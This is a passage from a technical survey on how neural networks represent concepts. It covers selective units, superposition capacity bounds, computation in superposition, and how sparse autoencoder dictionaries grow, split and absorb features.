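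In all of these tests, the researchers chose the parts in advance. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead splits the activations into subspaces without using labels. In one layer, several subspaces mostly carried the current token or the one or two before it. Two others were hard to explain, though their contents seemed largely independent of the rest. A network can evidently keep some information separate even when it doesn't match a concept people recognise.

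### Selective units and the dispute in psychology

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether single units in trained networks stand for recognisable things. Page describes the camp that denies this as favouring "thoroughgoing distributed representation", in which no unit stands for a particular word or face. Its supporters often pointed out that standard training does not usually produce such units. For instance, a network that learns to connect the sounds of words to their meanings typically does not have a separate hidden unit for each word.

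Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, checked this systematically in networks with one hidden layer. The inputs were 500-bit strings in ten classes. In the standard version, all members of a class had ones in the same 50 positions, and the other positions were filled at random. The output for each class was a pattern over 50 units. Gale and colleagues called a hidden unit selective if its activations for one class did not overlap with its activations for the other nine.

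Usually, up to 10% of the hidden units were selective. Gale and colleagues varied the task to find out what produces them:

- Shared features were essential. When the researchers randomly switched off about 40% of the ones in each class's block, selective units disappeared, although ones were still almost twice as common there as elsewhere.
- Smaller training sets produced more selective units.
- Dropout, which disables a random fraction of hidden units at each training step, had a large effect at high rates. The average number of selective units was 18 without it, 21 at a rate of 50% and 74 at 90%.
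- One-hot outputs, with a single output unit for each class, almost eliminated selective units from the hidden layer.

The effect of dropout seems surprising because resistance to damage is a standard argument for distributed codes. Gale and colleagues reason that at a dropout rate of 20%, a fully distributed pattern loses a fifth of its units every time, while a single selective unit is untouched four times out of five. If there are several copies of that unit, dropout is unlikely to remove them all at once. Page makes a similar point about the brain, where duplicate units for a familiar face would preserve its representation if one cell died.

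A selective unit is a localist feature for a class. The ten classes exclude one another, so a layer made up entirely of selective units would be a one-hot code with duplicates. In the actual layers, at least 90% of the units were not selective. Those units may have formed a dense code, but the experiment does not prove it, since a unit that isn't selective for a class could still represent something else.

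Bowers has also argued that selective units are needed to hold several items in mind at once. Thorpe's dense code can't do this, a failure that psychologists call the superposition catastrophe. Gale and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks learned selective units when they had to keep several items active together. These units are localist features, but the code is not one-hot, because more than one unit is on. Transformers may face less pressure to learn such units, since they keep a separate activation vector for each token and so don't have to fit a whole sentence into one.

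### Fractured and entangled representations

The strongest case that trained networks are not compositional comes from networks that draw pictures. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. The ideal opposite is a unified factored representation. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) calls a representation unified if the network represents each regularity once and reuses it, and factored if the network keeps independent factors apart.

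Kumar and colleagues' networks take a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and output its colour. Running a network on every pixel produces a picture, and plotting a hidden unit's activation at every pixel produces a picture of that unit. One network, which draws a skull, comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing which ones should have offspring. Kumar and colleagues converted it into an ordinary layered network. They then gave a copy random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, until it drew the same skull.

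The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but their hidden units are very different. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and particular units correspond to the outline, the eyes or the mouth. In the trained network, most units show irregular patches, and the picture becomes symmetrical only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the mouth or close an eye, while in the trained network it only distorts the skull.

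Individual units could look irregular even if the network had a compositional code, because that code could be rotated relative to the units. Kumar and colleagues therefore also examined the main directions of variation in each layer and changed the weights along random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, which makes a simple rotation unlikely and suggests that the network has something close to a dense code. Fracture, where one concept has several separate representations, is a further problem that none of Thorpe's codes describes.

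How far this applies to language models is uncertain. A network that learns one picture sees every pixel and never has to handle a new combination of parts, so training does little to make it use the similarity between the two halves. For larger models, Kumar and colleagues mainly offer examples of behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong every time. They infer that the model used different procedures for different objects. A single procedure that is sensitive to irrelevant words could also produce these errors. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors become harder to find in larger models, but argue that the internal disorder could remain.

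Shai and colleagues see their results as a reason for optimism on this question, but the two studies measure different things. Separate subspaces show that a representation is factored, not that it is unified. In the main experiment by Shai and colleagues, three of the five processes followed identical rules. A network could update all three beliefs with one mechanism, which would make it unified, or learn the same rules three times, which would make it fractured, and the number of dimensions would be the same in either case.

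There is also evidence that gradient descent can produce more orderly representations if the training objective rewards them. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress and rebuild the first network's activations, and penalised the first network when these were hard to compress. In networks trained to draw a butterfly, this penalty made the hidden units follow the butterfly's symmetry much more closely. The method also helped a small transformer learn division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. With the usual training, the transformer fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new ones. With the penalty, it typically solved new ones in about a twelfth as many steps.

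## How many concepts a layer can store and use

Even if a network's code is compositional, it may contain too many concepts to list. A layer of m units can hold only m directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles may differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with m. This growth is different from the exponential gap between mixtures and RBMs, though people often confuse the two. The gap comes from combinations of active units, whereas here each direction can stand for a single concept, which makes this a matter of superposition rather than composition. The growth in directions also bears more directly on interpretability, because a method that lists one direction per concept might need an exponentially long list. The length needed depends on how many of these directions a network can use.

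### Nearly perpendicular directions

Random directions are enough to prove the claim, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. Each direction is a vector with m coordinates, and a coin toss sets each coordinate to 1/√m for heads or −1/√m for tails, so every vector has length 1. The overlap of two vectors is their dot product, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random vectors, the positive and negative terms of the dot product mostly cancel. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical size of the overlap is 1/√4096, or 1/64.

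Large overlaps between random vectors are extremely rare. The probability that two random vectors in m dimensions overlap by more than c, with either sign, is at most 2e^(−mc²/2). N vectors form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair overlaps by more than c is less than N²e^(−mc²/2). If this bound is at most 1, some set of N vectors has no overlap above c. This holds for N up to e^(mc²/4). In 4,096 dimensions, that guarantees about 28,000 directions with overlaps of at most 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ with overlaps of at most 0.2. Doubling the number of dimensions squares both numbers.

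When concepts' directions overlap, a readout along one direction also picks up every other active concept, in proportion to the overlap. Researchers call this interference. If twenty other concepts are equally active and each overlaps by 0.1 with the same sign, together they contribute 2, which is twice the signal from the concept itself. If no other concept is active, there is no interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that networks can tolerate overlap because most concepts are absent from most inputs. It points out that language models contain information about several of the paper's own authors, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens.

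This account assumes that a layer represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested this on a small scale in a vision transformer, a network that turns an image into a vector. They added the vector for a picture of an elephant to the vector for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the vector for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the sum was clearly more similar to the vector for the combined picture than the vectors for the two separate pictures were to each other. Adding the raw pixels did not have this effect.

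### Toy models of superposition

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces overlapping directions by building a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list of numbers, one per concept. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a smaller hidden layer, where each concept has a direction. It rebuilds each concept's value by taking the dot product of the hidden layer's activations with that same direction, adding a constant and applying a rectifier. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on more important concepts.

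With five concepts and two hidden dimensions, the network stored more concepts as sparsity increased. When all the concepts were always active, it stored only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the rectifier never stored more concepts than it had dimensions.

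The rectifier can remove interference. Suppose only one concept is active. A readout for another concept then returns the overlap between the two directions, although the correct answer is zero. If the overlap is negative, the rectifier sets it to zero, which removes the error. If it is slightly positive, adding a negative constant before the rectifier can push it below zero, but this also slightly lowers the readouts for active concepts. Most remaining errors come from inputs with several active concepts, which become rare as sparsity increases.

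The network doesn't always store every concept. In Elhage and colleagues' phase diagrams, a concept could have its own dimension, share one or be left out, with abrupt changes between these outcomes. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same network with equally important concepts. It distinguishes partial representation, where the network leaves out some concepts and the others overlap, from full representation, where it stores them all.

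In these experiments with 400 equally important concepts, doubling the number of hidden dimensions doubled the number of concepts the network stored, so growth was linear rather than exponential. This happened because each concept was active with a fixed probability q, so adding concepts also increased the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues use a result from signal processing to show that the number of concepts recoverable from m hidden dimensions is then at most about m/(q ln(1/q)), ignoring constants. That is about 145 concepts per dimension if each is active once in a thousand inputs, and about 72,000 if each is active once in a million.

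The number of concepts a layer stores can grow exponentially only if the number active at once stays fixed, so the average concept must become exponentially rare. The geometry alone would allow directions for 6 × 10¹⁷ concepts. But if twenty were active at a time, the average concept would appear once in 3 × 10¹⁶ inputs, and no training set is large enough for a network to learn a concept that rare.

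### Two concepts in one dimension

The number of concepts a layer can hold also depends on how the rest of the network reads them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* illustrates this with two concepts and a single hidden number. Each concept independently has the value 1 (active) with probability p, and 0 (inactive) otherwise. The hidden number h is the first value minus the second, so it is 1 when only the first concept is active, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither or both are.

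A rectifier applied to h recovers the first concept, and a rectifier applied to −h recovers the second. Both are correct unless the two concepts are active together, which happens with probability p². In that case h is 0 and each readout is off by 1, so the mean squared error is p². The survey scores a readout by R², the share of a concept's variance that it explains. A perfect readout scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Since each concept has variance p(1 − p), the rectifier scores

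R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 0.89 when p is 0.1 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the concepts become rarer.

A linear estimate multiplies h by a number and adds a constant. Each concept contributes half of the variance of h, and a linear function cannot separate the two halves, so the best linear estimate has an R² of exactly 1/2, however rare the concepts are. It is more accurate than the rectifier only when p is above 1/3.

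So a linear estimate can score badly on a concept that the network could read almost perfectly. The limit of 1/2 applies to estimates of the concept's value and disappears if the readout only has to decide whether the concept is active. Checking whether h is above 1/2 also detects the first concept correctly except when both concepts are active. In this example the concept still has a direction that a researcher could find and label.

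### Width needed to read every combination

Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for linear readouts to work. They assume N concepts with values between −1 and 1, at most k of which are non-zero at once. The activation vector is the sum of the concepts' directions, each multiplied by its concept's value. Each concept has one fixed linear readout, which must recover the concept's value to within ε for every combination of at most k active concepts.

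For any fixed error ε, a width of order k² log N is enough to store N concepts with k active at once. If every overlap is below ε/k, the total interference from k active concepts is below ε. The proof with coin tosses shows how many directions can have overlaps that small, and solving its formula for the width gives 4k² ln N/ε². For a million concepts with ten active and an error of up to 1/2, this is about 22,000 dimensions. Raising the number of concepts to a billion increases the width only to about 33,000, whereas keeping a million concepts and doubling the number active to twenty increases it to about 88,000.

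Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement can do much better. The width m must be at least of order (k²/log k) · log(N/k), as long as k is small compared with N and the permitted error is not too small. Their proof uses a table with a row for each readout and a column for each concept, where each entry is the readout's response to the concept. The diagonal entries have to be close to 1 and the others should be small. But the table's rank is at most m, and a low-rank table with diagonal entries close to 1 can't have small entries everywhere else.

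Garg and colleagues apply this fact to every large group of concepts and find at least one readout that responds too strongly to 2k other concepts. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so an input in which only these k concepts are active pushes the readout past its permitted error. Adding a constant to the readout and then applying a rectifier doesn't materially change the bound for on/off concepts, because a rectifier never reverses the order of two values. This is consistent with the one-dimensional example, where the rectifier did better on average but still failed when both concepts were active.

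The proof also covers readouts whose direction differs from the concept's own. Garg and colleagues construct a layer in which all the concepts' directions are nearly parallel and each readout is almost perpendicular to its concept's direction, yet every readout works. The angle between two concepts' directions is therefore a risky way to judge whether the concepts are distinct. However, the construction needs long vectors. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1, each readout must lie close to its concept's direction, and the directions of different concepts must be nearly perpendicular.

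### Cheaper ways to read

More elaborate decoding reduces the width's dependence on k from quadratic to linear. A method called basis pursuit finds the set of concept values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activations. It recovers the values exactly with a width of order k log(N/k), provided that there is no noise and the concepts' directions are known. The directions must also satisfy a condition called restricted isometry, which suitable random directions do.

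Specifying which twenty of a million concepts are active takes about 338 bits, and an activation vector of 4,096 numbers can carry far more than that. The quadratic requirement comes from having to read each concept in a single linear step. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, points out that a standard sparse autoencoder also reads each concept in a single step, so it has much the same limits as a linear readout. A transformer could decode concepts in a more elaborate way over several layers. Vompa infers that language models could use concepts packed too closely for a standard sparse autoencoder to recover. This is plausible, but the inference is based on what transformers are able to compute, not on an observation of one doing so.

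The quadratic width requirement is also a worst case. Vompa considers one fixed set of active concepts with randomly chosen directions. Some of the interference is then positive and some negative, so the total grows roughly as the square root of k, and a width of order k log N is enough for a linear readout to succeed with high probability. For a million concepts with ten active and no noise, Vompa's bound gives about 1,500 dimensions for all the readouts to be within 1/2 of the correct values with 99% probability. Under the same conditions, up to 26 of the million concepts could be active in 4,096 dimensions.

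Directions in trained networks are not spread quite as evenly as random directions. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, examined 40 released matrices of directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the layers of a model. For each, they calculated the lowest average squared interference that any linear readout could achieve. Random matrices of the same shapes were within 0.05% of the theoretical minimum, while the released ones were between 0.6% and 20% above it. In the worst case, it also took 4 to 40 fewer active concepts to make some concept unreadable in a released matrix than in a random one. Sparse autoencoders trained on a model with random weights came much closer to the minimum, so most of the excess must come from what the models had learned. Guarantees derived for random directions therefore slightly overstate what holds for the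 directions in trained networks.

### Computing with stored concepts

A network has to compute new concepts, such as "red and round" from "red" and "round", as well as preserve the ones it receives. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, show that computing concepts takes far more resources than storing them. If only a fixed number of on/off concepts are active at a time, a layer can store D of them using on the order of log D dimensions. But a fixed-depth network of width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m new concepts.

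The second result limits the number of outputs, D, when one architecture must be able to perform every task in a family, with different parameters for each task. Each task is an ordered list of D outputs, and each output is active when two particular inputs are both active. Adler and Shavit prove the limit by counting. The D outputs can appear in D! different orders, and each order is a different function that needs its own parameter setting. Distinguishing D! settings takes log₂(D!) bits, which is roughly D log₂ D. A network with a fixed number of m × m weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight has only order m² bits. Therefore D log D can be at most of order m², and D at most of order m²/log m.

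The limit still applies if the network makes some mistakes. Each output has one test input, in which only that output's two inputs are active, and the network can be wrong on any fixed fraction of these test inputs below one half. To allow for this, Adler and Shavit count only orders that differ on too many test inputs for mistakes to make them look alike. The minimum number of parameter bits is the same for any activation function and any wiring. Only converting bits to width requires square matrices and a fixed depth and precision.

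For a layer of 4,096 units, m² is about 16.8 million and log₂ m is 12, so the limit is about 1.4 million concepts if we ignore constants, which can change it by a factor of ten or so. A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has enough bits to specify one ordering of about 914,000 outputs at one bit per weight, or about 12 million at 16 bits per weight. The limit grows with width in the same way in every case.

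| Width m | Directions with overlaps of at most 0.2 | Computed concepts, m²/log₂ m |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | at least 7.8 × 10⁸ | about 381,000 |
| 4,096 | at least 6.1 × 10¹⁷ | about 1.4 million |
| 8,192 | at least 3.8 × 10³⁵ | about 5.2 million |

Doubling a layer's width squares the number of directions that fit in it, but multiplies the number of concepts it can compute with by a little less than four, so the number of concepts grows polynomially with width. A list of only the concepts that the network computes therefore need not be exponentially long, even though exponentially many directions would fit.

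Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit. It computes D outputs with order √D · log D units per layer, and both its inputs and its outputs are in superposition. Most outputs get a random set of units, and the network sends both of the relevant inputs to that set. Each unit adds what it receives and subtracts 1, so without interference from other sets it stays at zero unless both inputs are active. The sets overlap, which creates some noise, but the network removes it by averaging over each set and applying thresholds, so later layers receive clean inputs. The main version assumes at most two active inputs. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the number of units by a factor of order k · 2ᵏ · log N, and for k = 20 the first two terms alone multiply to about 21 million. This growth is a weakness of this particular construction, and a better one may exist.

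### When more concepts are readable

The limit applies to an architecture that must handle any task in a family, but some individual tasks can exceed it. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study computing the AND of every pair of N inputs. They connect each unit to a random subset of the inputs, so that it activates when at least two of them are active. To read a pair's AND, they average the units connected to both inputs. When a fixed number of inputs are active and the inputs are themselves in superposition, the layer needs a width m of about √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. It can therefore provide about m⁴/2 readable ANDs, far above the limit of m²/log m.

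Computing the AND of every pair of concepts is always the same task, so the network needs no parameters to record which pairs to compute or in what order. The task doesn't include the readouts for individual pairs. Hänni and colleagues prove that even a layer with random weights makes all the ANDs readable. A researcher who trains a probe for "red and round" may therefore find a direction for it in a network that never uses the combination. Garg and colleagues note that the next layer applies only as many linear readouts as it has units, however many others would have worked.

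A network may also be unable to combine two concepts even when a threshold can separate inputs with each concept from inputs without it. Hänni and colleagues construct two such concepts whose AND remains inseparable even after another layer of units, because the gap between "yes" and "no" can be arbitrarily small. They therefore require each readout to stay within a fixed error of 0 or 1, which allows the concepts to be combined.

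The all-pairs task also suggests that if a layer's concepts outnumber the limit, their rules must follow some regular pattern, because the parameters don't have enough bits to store an independent rule for each concept. A researcher could then describe the pattern, such as "the AND of any two inputs", instead of listing every case.

### The limit in trained networks

A trained language model computes one function, so the limit does not strictly apply to it. Adler and Shavit reply that the architecture could have learned many other functions from other data. To make this precise, they suggest shuffling the words of a training text at random and training the same architecture on each version. They do not prove that sufficiently different shuffles always lead to sufficiently different functions, but if this were true, the parameters would need at least order r log r bits for a text of r words.

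The strongest form of the limit also assumes that two networks are different if they compute the same concepts in a different order, which may not matter inside a real network. Without this assumption, and with a small error rate allowed, Adler and Shavit prove only that D outputs need order D bits, provided the list includes no more than half of all possible pairs. That still limits a layer of m units to order m² concepts, or about 17 million for 4,096 units, again ignoring constants.

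These gaps do not seem serious for most of the knowledge in a language model. Facts such as which capital belongs to which country follow no general rule, so the model has to store each one in its parameters, and the counting argument applies. The argument doesn't depend on how the parameters are arranged, so it also covers a whole network. For example, seven billion 16-bit parameters have enough bits to specify the order of at most about 3.7 billion ANDs.

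Experiments with small networks show that training can produce computation in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden units to output the absolute values of 100 numbers. When the numbers were almost always zero, each unit helped compute many of the outputs. Adler and Shavit report that later work found that small networks trained to compute ANDs learn to route inputs to sets of units much as Adler and Shavit's own construction does.

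Whether a layer computes with more concepts than it has units depends on the training objective. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes experiments in which a network with 50 hidden units has to apply a rectifier to each of 100 sparse inputs. When trained with squared error, the network handled half of the inputs and ignored the rest. An earlier experiment had seemed to do better, but the advantage came from an extra linear term in the task and vanished when researchers removed it. When trained with errors raised to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network handled all 100 inputs. Each input used five to seven units, and each unit contributed to ten to twelve inputs.

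A real layer may compute far fewer concepts than the theoretical limits allow. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a small network trained on the all-pairs task and reports that it does not approach these limits, because the setup restricts the number of units but allows many parameters.

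## How large a dictionary of features has to be

A network with a fixed number of parameters can compute with only a limited number of concepts, so a complete list of them need not be exponentially long. But researchers have to infer that list from the network's activations, and their method could produce a far longer one. The main method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose list of directions is called a dictionary. SAEs are therefore the best test of the third premise, that feature-inspection methods presuppose local codes.

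### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activation vector x of one layer, usually for one token, and rebuilds it from a few entries in its dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has its own input weights and direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes the standard design, which has four parts.

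1. The encoder gives each latent i a score, eᵢ·x + aᵢ, where eᵢ is a list of weights and aᵢ is a constant.

2. A sparsity rule sets most scores to zero. The simplest rule is a rectifier, which removes negative scores. A TopK rule keeps only the k highest scores for each input. What remains is the latent's activation, fᵢ.

3. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by the latent's direction dᵢ and adds everything up, together with a constant vector b. With m latents, the reconstruction is x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b.

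4. The loss is |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ). The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. A TopK autoencoder can do without the penalty, because its rule already limits the number of active latents.

The directions usually have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making them longer and the activations smaller. Training minimises the loss over hundreds of millions of tokens. A researcher or a language model then reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common.

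This procedure treats every latent as a localist feature, but it does not assume a one-hot code, because the decoder adds up several latents at a time. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 768-dimensional layers. Five appear here.

| Latents in the dictionary | Average number active | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
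| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The dictionary grew 128-fold while the number of active latents stayed at around 40, whereas a one-hot code would have one active latent in every row. An SAE is a compositional code, so the third premise is true of it only if "local" means one concept per unit. The proof about mixtures and RBMs concerns the other meaning, one active unit per input.

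### One latent per combination

The number of latents can still grow exponentially, because a latent may come to stand for a combination of concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes, much like Thorpe's example. An SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, or nine, one for each combination. A blue square activates two latents in the first case and only one in the second. The nine-latent dictionary is larger, but its activations are sparser, and the loss rewards sparsity.

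If each input has v attributes with s possible values each, a dictionary with one latent per value needs s × v latents, and one with a latent for every combination of values needs sᵛ. With five attributes of ten values each, the first dictionary needs 50 latents and the second needs 100,000. Dictionaries of intermediate size group some of the attributes and have one latent for each combination of values within a group.

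| What each latent stands for | Latents | Active per input | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute value | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| A pair of values, with the fifth attribute alone | 210 | 3 | 3.83 |
| Three values, or the other two | 1,100 | 2 | 3.15 |
| All five values | 100,000 | 1 | 2.24 |

The last column follows from the Pythagorean theorem. Five perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a sum of length √5, or about 2.24, so a latent that points along their sum needs an activation of √5 to reproduce that sum. All four dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly, so the loss is lowest for the last dictionary. The encoder can also learn that dictionary easily. If a latent's weights are the sum of its five value vectors and its constant is −4, its score is 1 when all five values match and zero or less otherwise. Multiplying the weights and the constant by √5 gives the right activation.

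The last dictionary is a one-hot code, and it grows exponentially with the number of attributes for the same reason a mixture of product distributions does. With eight attributes it would need 100 million latents, compared with 80 for the first dictionary. But the network in this example has only 50 directions. The sparsity rule adds the extra 99,950 entries, so they reflect a flaw in the method rather than the size of the network's code.

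Real SAEs have fewer latents than the last row would require. A researcher fixes the number of latents in advance, so an SAE can give separate latents only to the most common combinations. The training data also set a limit. In 500 million tokens, 100,000 equally common combinations would each appear about 5,000 times, but 100 million would each appear only five times.

Combination latents also work badly when concepts vary in strength. Suppose blue has strength 1 and square has strength 0.5. A "blue square" latent that weights the two equally reconstructs both at 0.75 at best, which leaves a tenth of the squared length unexplained. Two separate latents would leave no error. The calculation therefore applies best to attributes that are either present or absent.

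The pattern appears clearly in at least one trained model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a study of addition that used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. Each sum had its own latent, like an entry in a lookup table.

### Splitting and absorption

Researchers noticed early that one latent in a small dictionary often becomes several in a larger one, which they call feature splitting. For example, a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting could mean that the larger dictionary captures finer distinctions that the network makes, or only that it represents the same information more sparsely.

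Leask and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. The reconstruction improves if the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and gets worse if the latent duplicates something already there. The similarity between a latent's direction and those in the smaller SAE predicted the outcome fairly well. Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". So much of the growth at this step was new content. Some of the remaining latents, however, resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once, as a combination of them would.

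To test whether such latents could be decomposed, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a larger dictionary. This SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein decomposed into latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

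This shows that many latents have recognisable parts, but the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. It doesn't show that the latent for Einstein is a mistake. A network can't work out Einstein's date of birth from "scientist", "German" and "famous", so it may need a feature for this particular combination to recall the date. The test examined only the dictionary's directions, so it doesn't show whether the network itself uses the combined feature or its parts.

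Splitting can also occur when a feature has no finer structure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports an experiment on artificial data drawn from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents for a wide range of penalty weights.

A related failure, absorption, is harder to notice. Suppose a network has a direction for "begins with S" and another for the word "short", which is active only when the first is. With one latent for each, both fire on "short" and their activations add up to 2. The SAE can instead add the "begins with S" direction to the latent for "short" and learn to keep the general latent inactive on that word. The reconstruction is the same, but only one latent fires. Its combined direction has length √2, so the sum falls to about 1.41. The general latent still looks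 like a detector for words that begin with S, and a researcher who reads its strongest examples will not see the exception.

Absorption occurred in an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The SAE's latent for words beginning with S did not fire on "short". Setting a separate latent for "short" to zero lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6. Zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Across a range of SAEs, the average rate of absorption for first letters reached about 0.35 and rose with the size of the dictionary.

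One remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which divides its dictionary into nested parts and requires each part to reconstruct the activations without the latents outside it. The latents in the smallest part therefore have to activate even in cases that more specialised latents outside it also cover. On Gemma-2-2B this reduced first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell by only two percentage points. But the nesting is the researcher's assumption, and in models trained on board games, where the correct features are known, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs.

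### Splitting that reverses

Absorption and splitting suggest that a larger dictionary may simply be a more fragmented one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that splitting is a stage that dictionaries pass through as they grow. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K out of M fixed directions, which they call atoms. Their main theorem concerns a dictionary with m latents, fewer than M, that also uses K at a time and comes close to the lowest possible error. Such a dictionary must contain the most common atoms. More exactly, it contains atom i if

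pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the atom is active, T(m) is the total of these shares for all atoms outside the m most common, and C is a constant that does not depend on m.

One example is a person who looks out of a window every day and sees a tree beside a sidewalk. With a very small vocabulary, they might invent the word "sidewalktree". But describing a tree on its own would take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" take up no more of the vocabulary and describe the lone tree in one word.

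The theorem and the calculation for five attributes give different results because they rest on different assumptions. In the calculation, the sparsest dictionary gave each combination its own latent, whereas Peng and colleagues prove that no exact dictionary can use fewer than K latents at a time. Their assumptions exclude attributes that never vary in strength and values, such as red and green, that never occur together. The theory therefore covers the case in which combination latents work badly anyway.

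The guarantee is also weak. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, a dictionary of a million latents is guaranteed to contain only about the thousand most common atoms, ignoring constants. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Larger dictionaries kept about as many broad features as smaller ones and added a longer tail of narrow ones. If splitting were the main process, the broad features would have disappeared.

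Some features disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned when it grew further. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on nearly all words beginning with "a". At 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" fired on only 24% of words beginning with "ab" and 34% of those beginning with "ap", and both prefixes had latents of their own. At 131,072 latents, a single latent again fired on at least 93% of the words with each of the four prefixes tested, and the prefixes also had separate latents. The dip vanished when the smaller dictionaries could use as many latents at once as the largest. That is good evidence that this kind of splitting comes from too strict a limit on how many latents can be active at once, which a researcher can relax without making the dictionary exponentially larger.

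These results are the best answer so far to the worry that features split endlessly, but Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on the internal layers of models that generate text. Researchers also have to guess the right value of K for a real network.

### The largest dictionaries

The largest dictionary that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists has 34 million latents. Anthropic trained it on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Only about 12 million of the latents ever fire on ordinary text, and the rest are called dead. OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Up to 90% of the latents in OpenAI's large dictionaries went dead without special measures, which reduced the figure to 7%.

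The parameters and computing power needed for a single SAE grow roughly linearly with its number of latents. An SAE with m latents on an n-dimensional layer has 2nm + n + m parameters. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained one with 73,728 latents on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. It has about 340 million parameters and took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. SAEs of this size for all 26 of the model's layers would have 8.8 billion parameters in total, several times as many as the model itself. Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

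Adding latents reduces the reconstruction error but does not eliminate it. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, researchers fitted the unexplained share to the formula 0.186 + 2.708 · m^(−0.317), where m is the number of latents. The formula gives 31% for 16,384 latents, 22% for a million and 20% for 34 million, and it stays above 18.6% however large the dictionary is.

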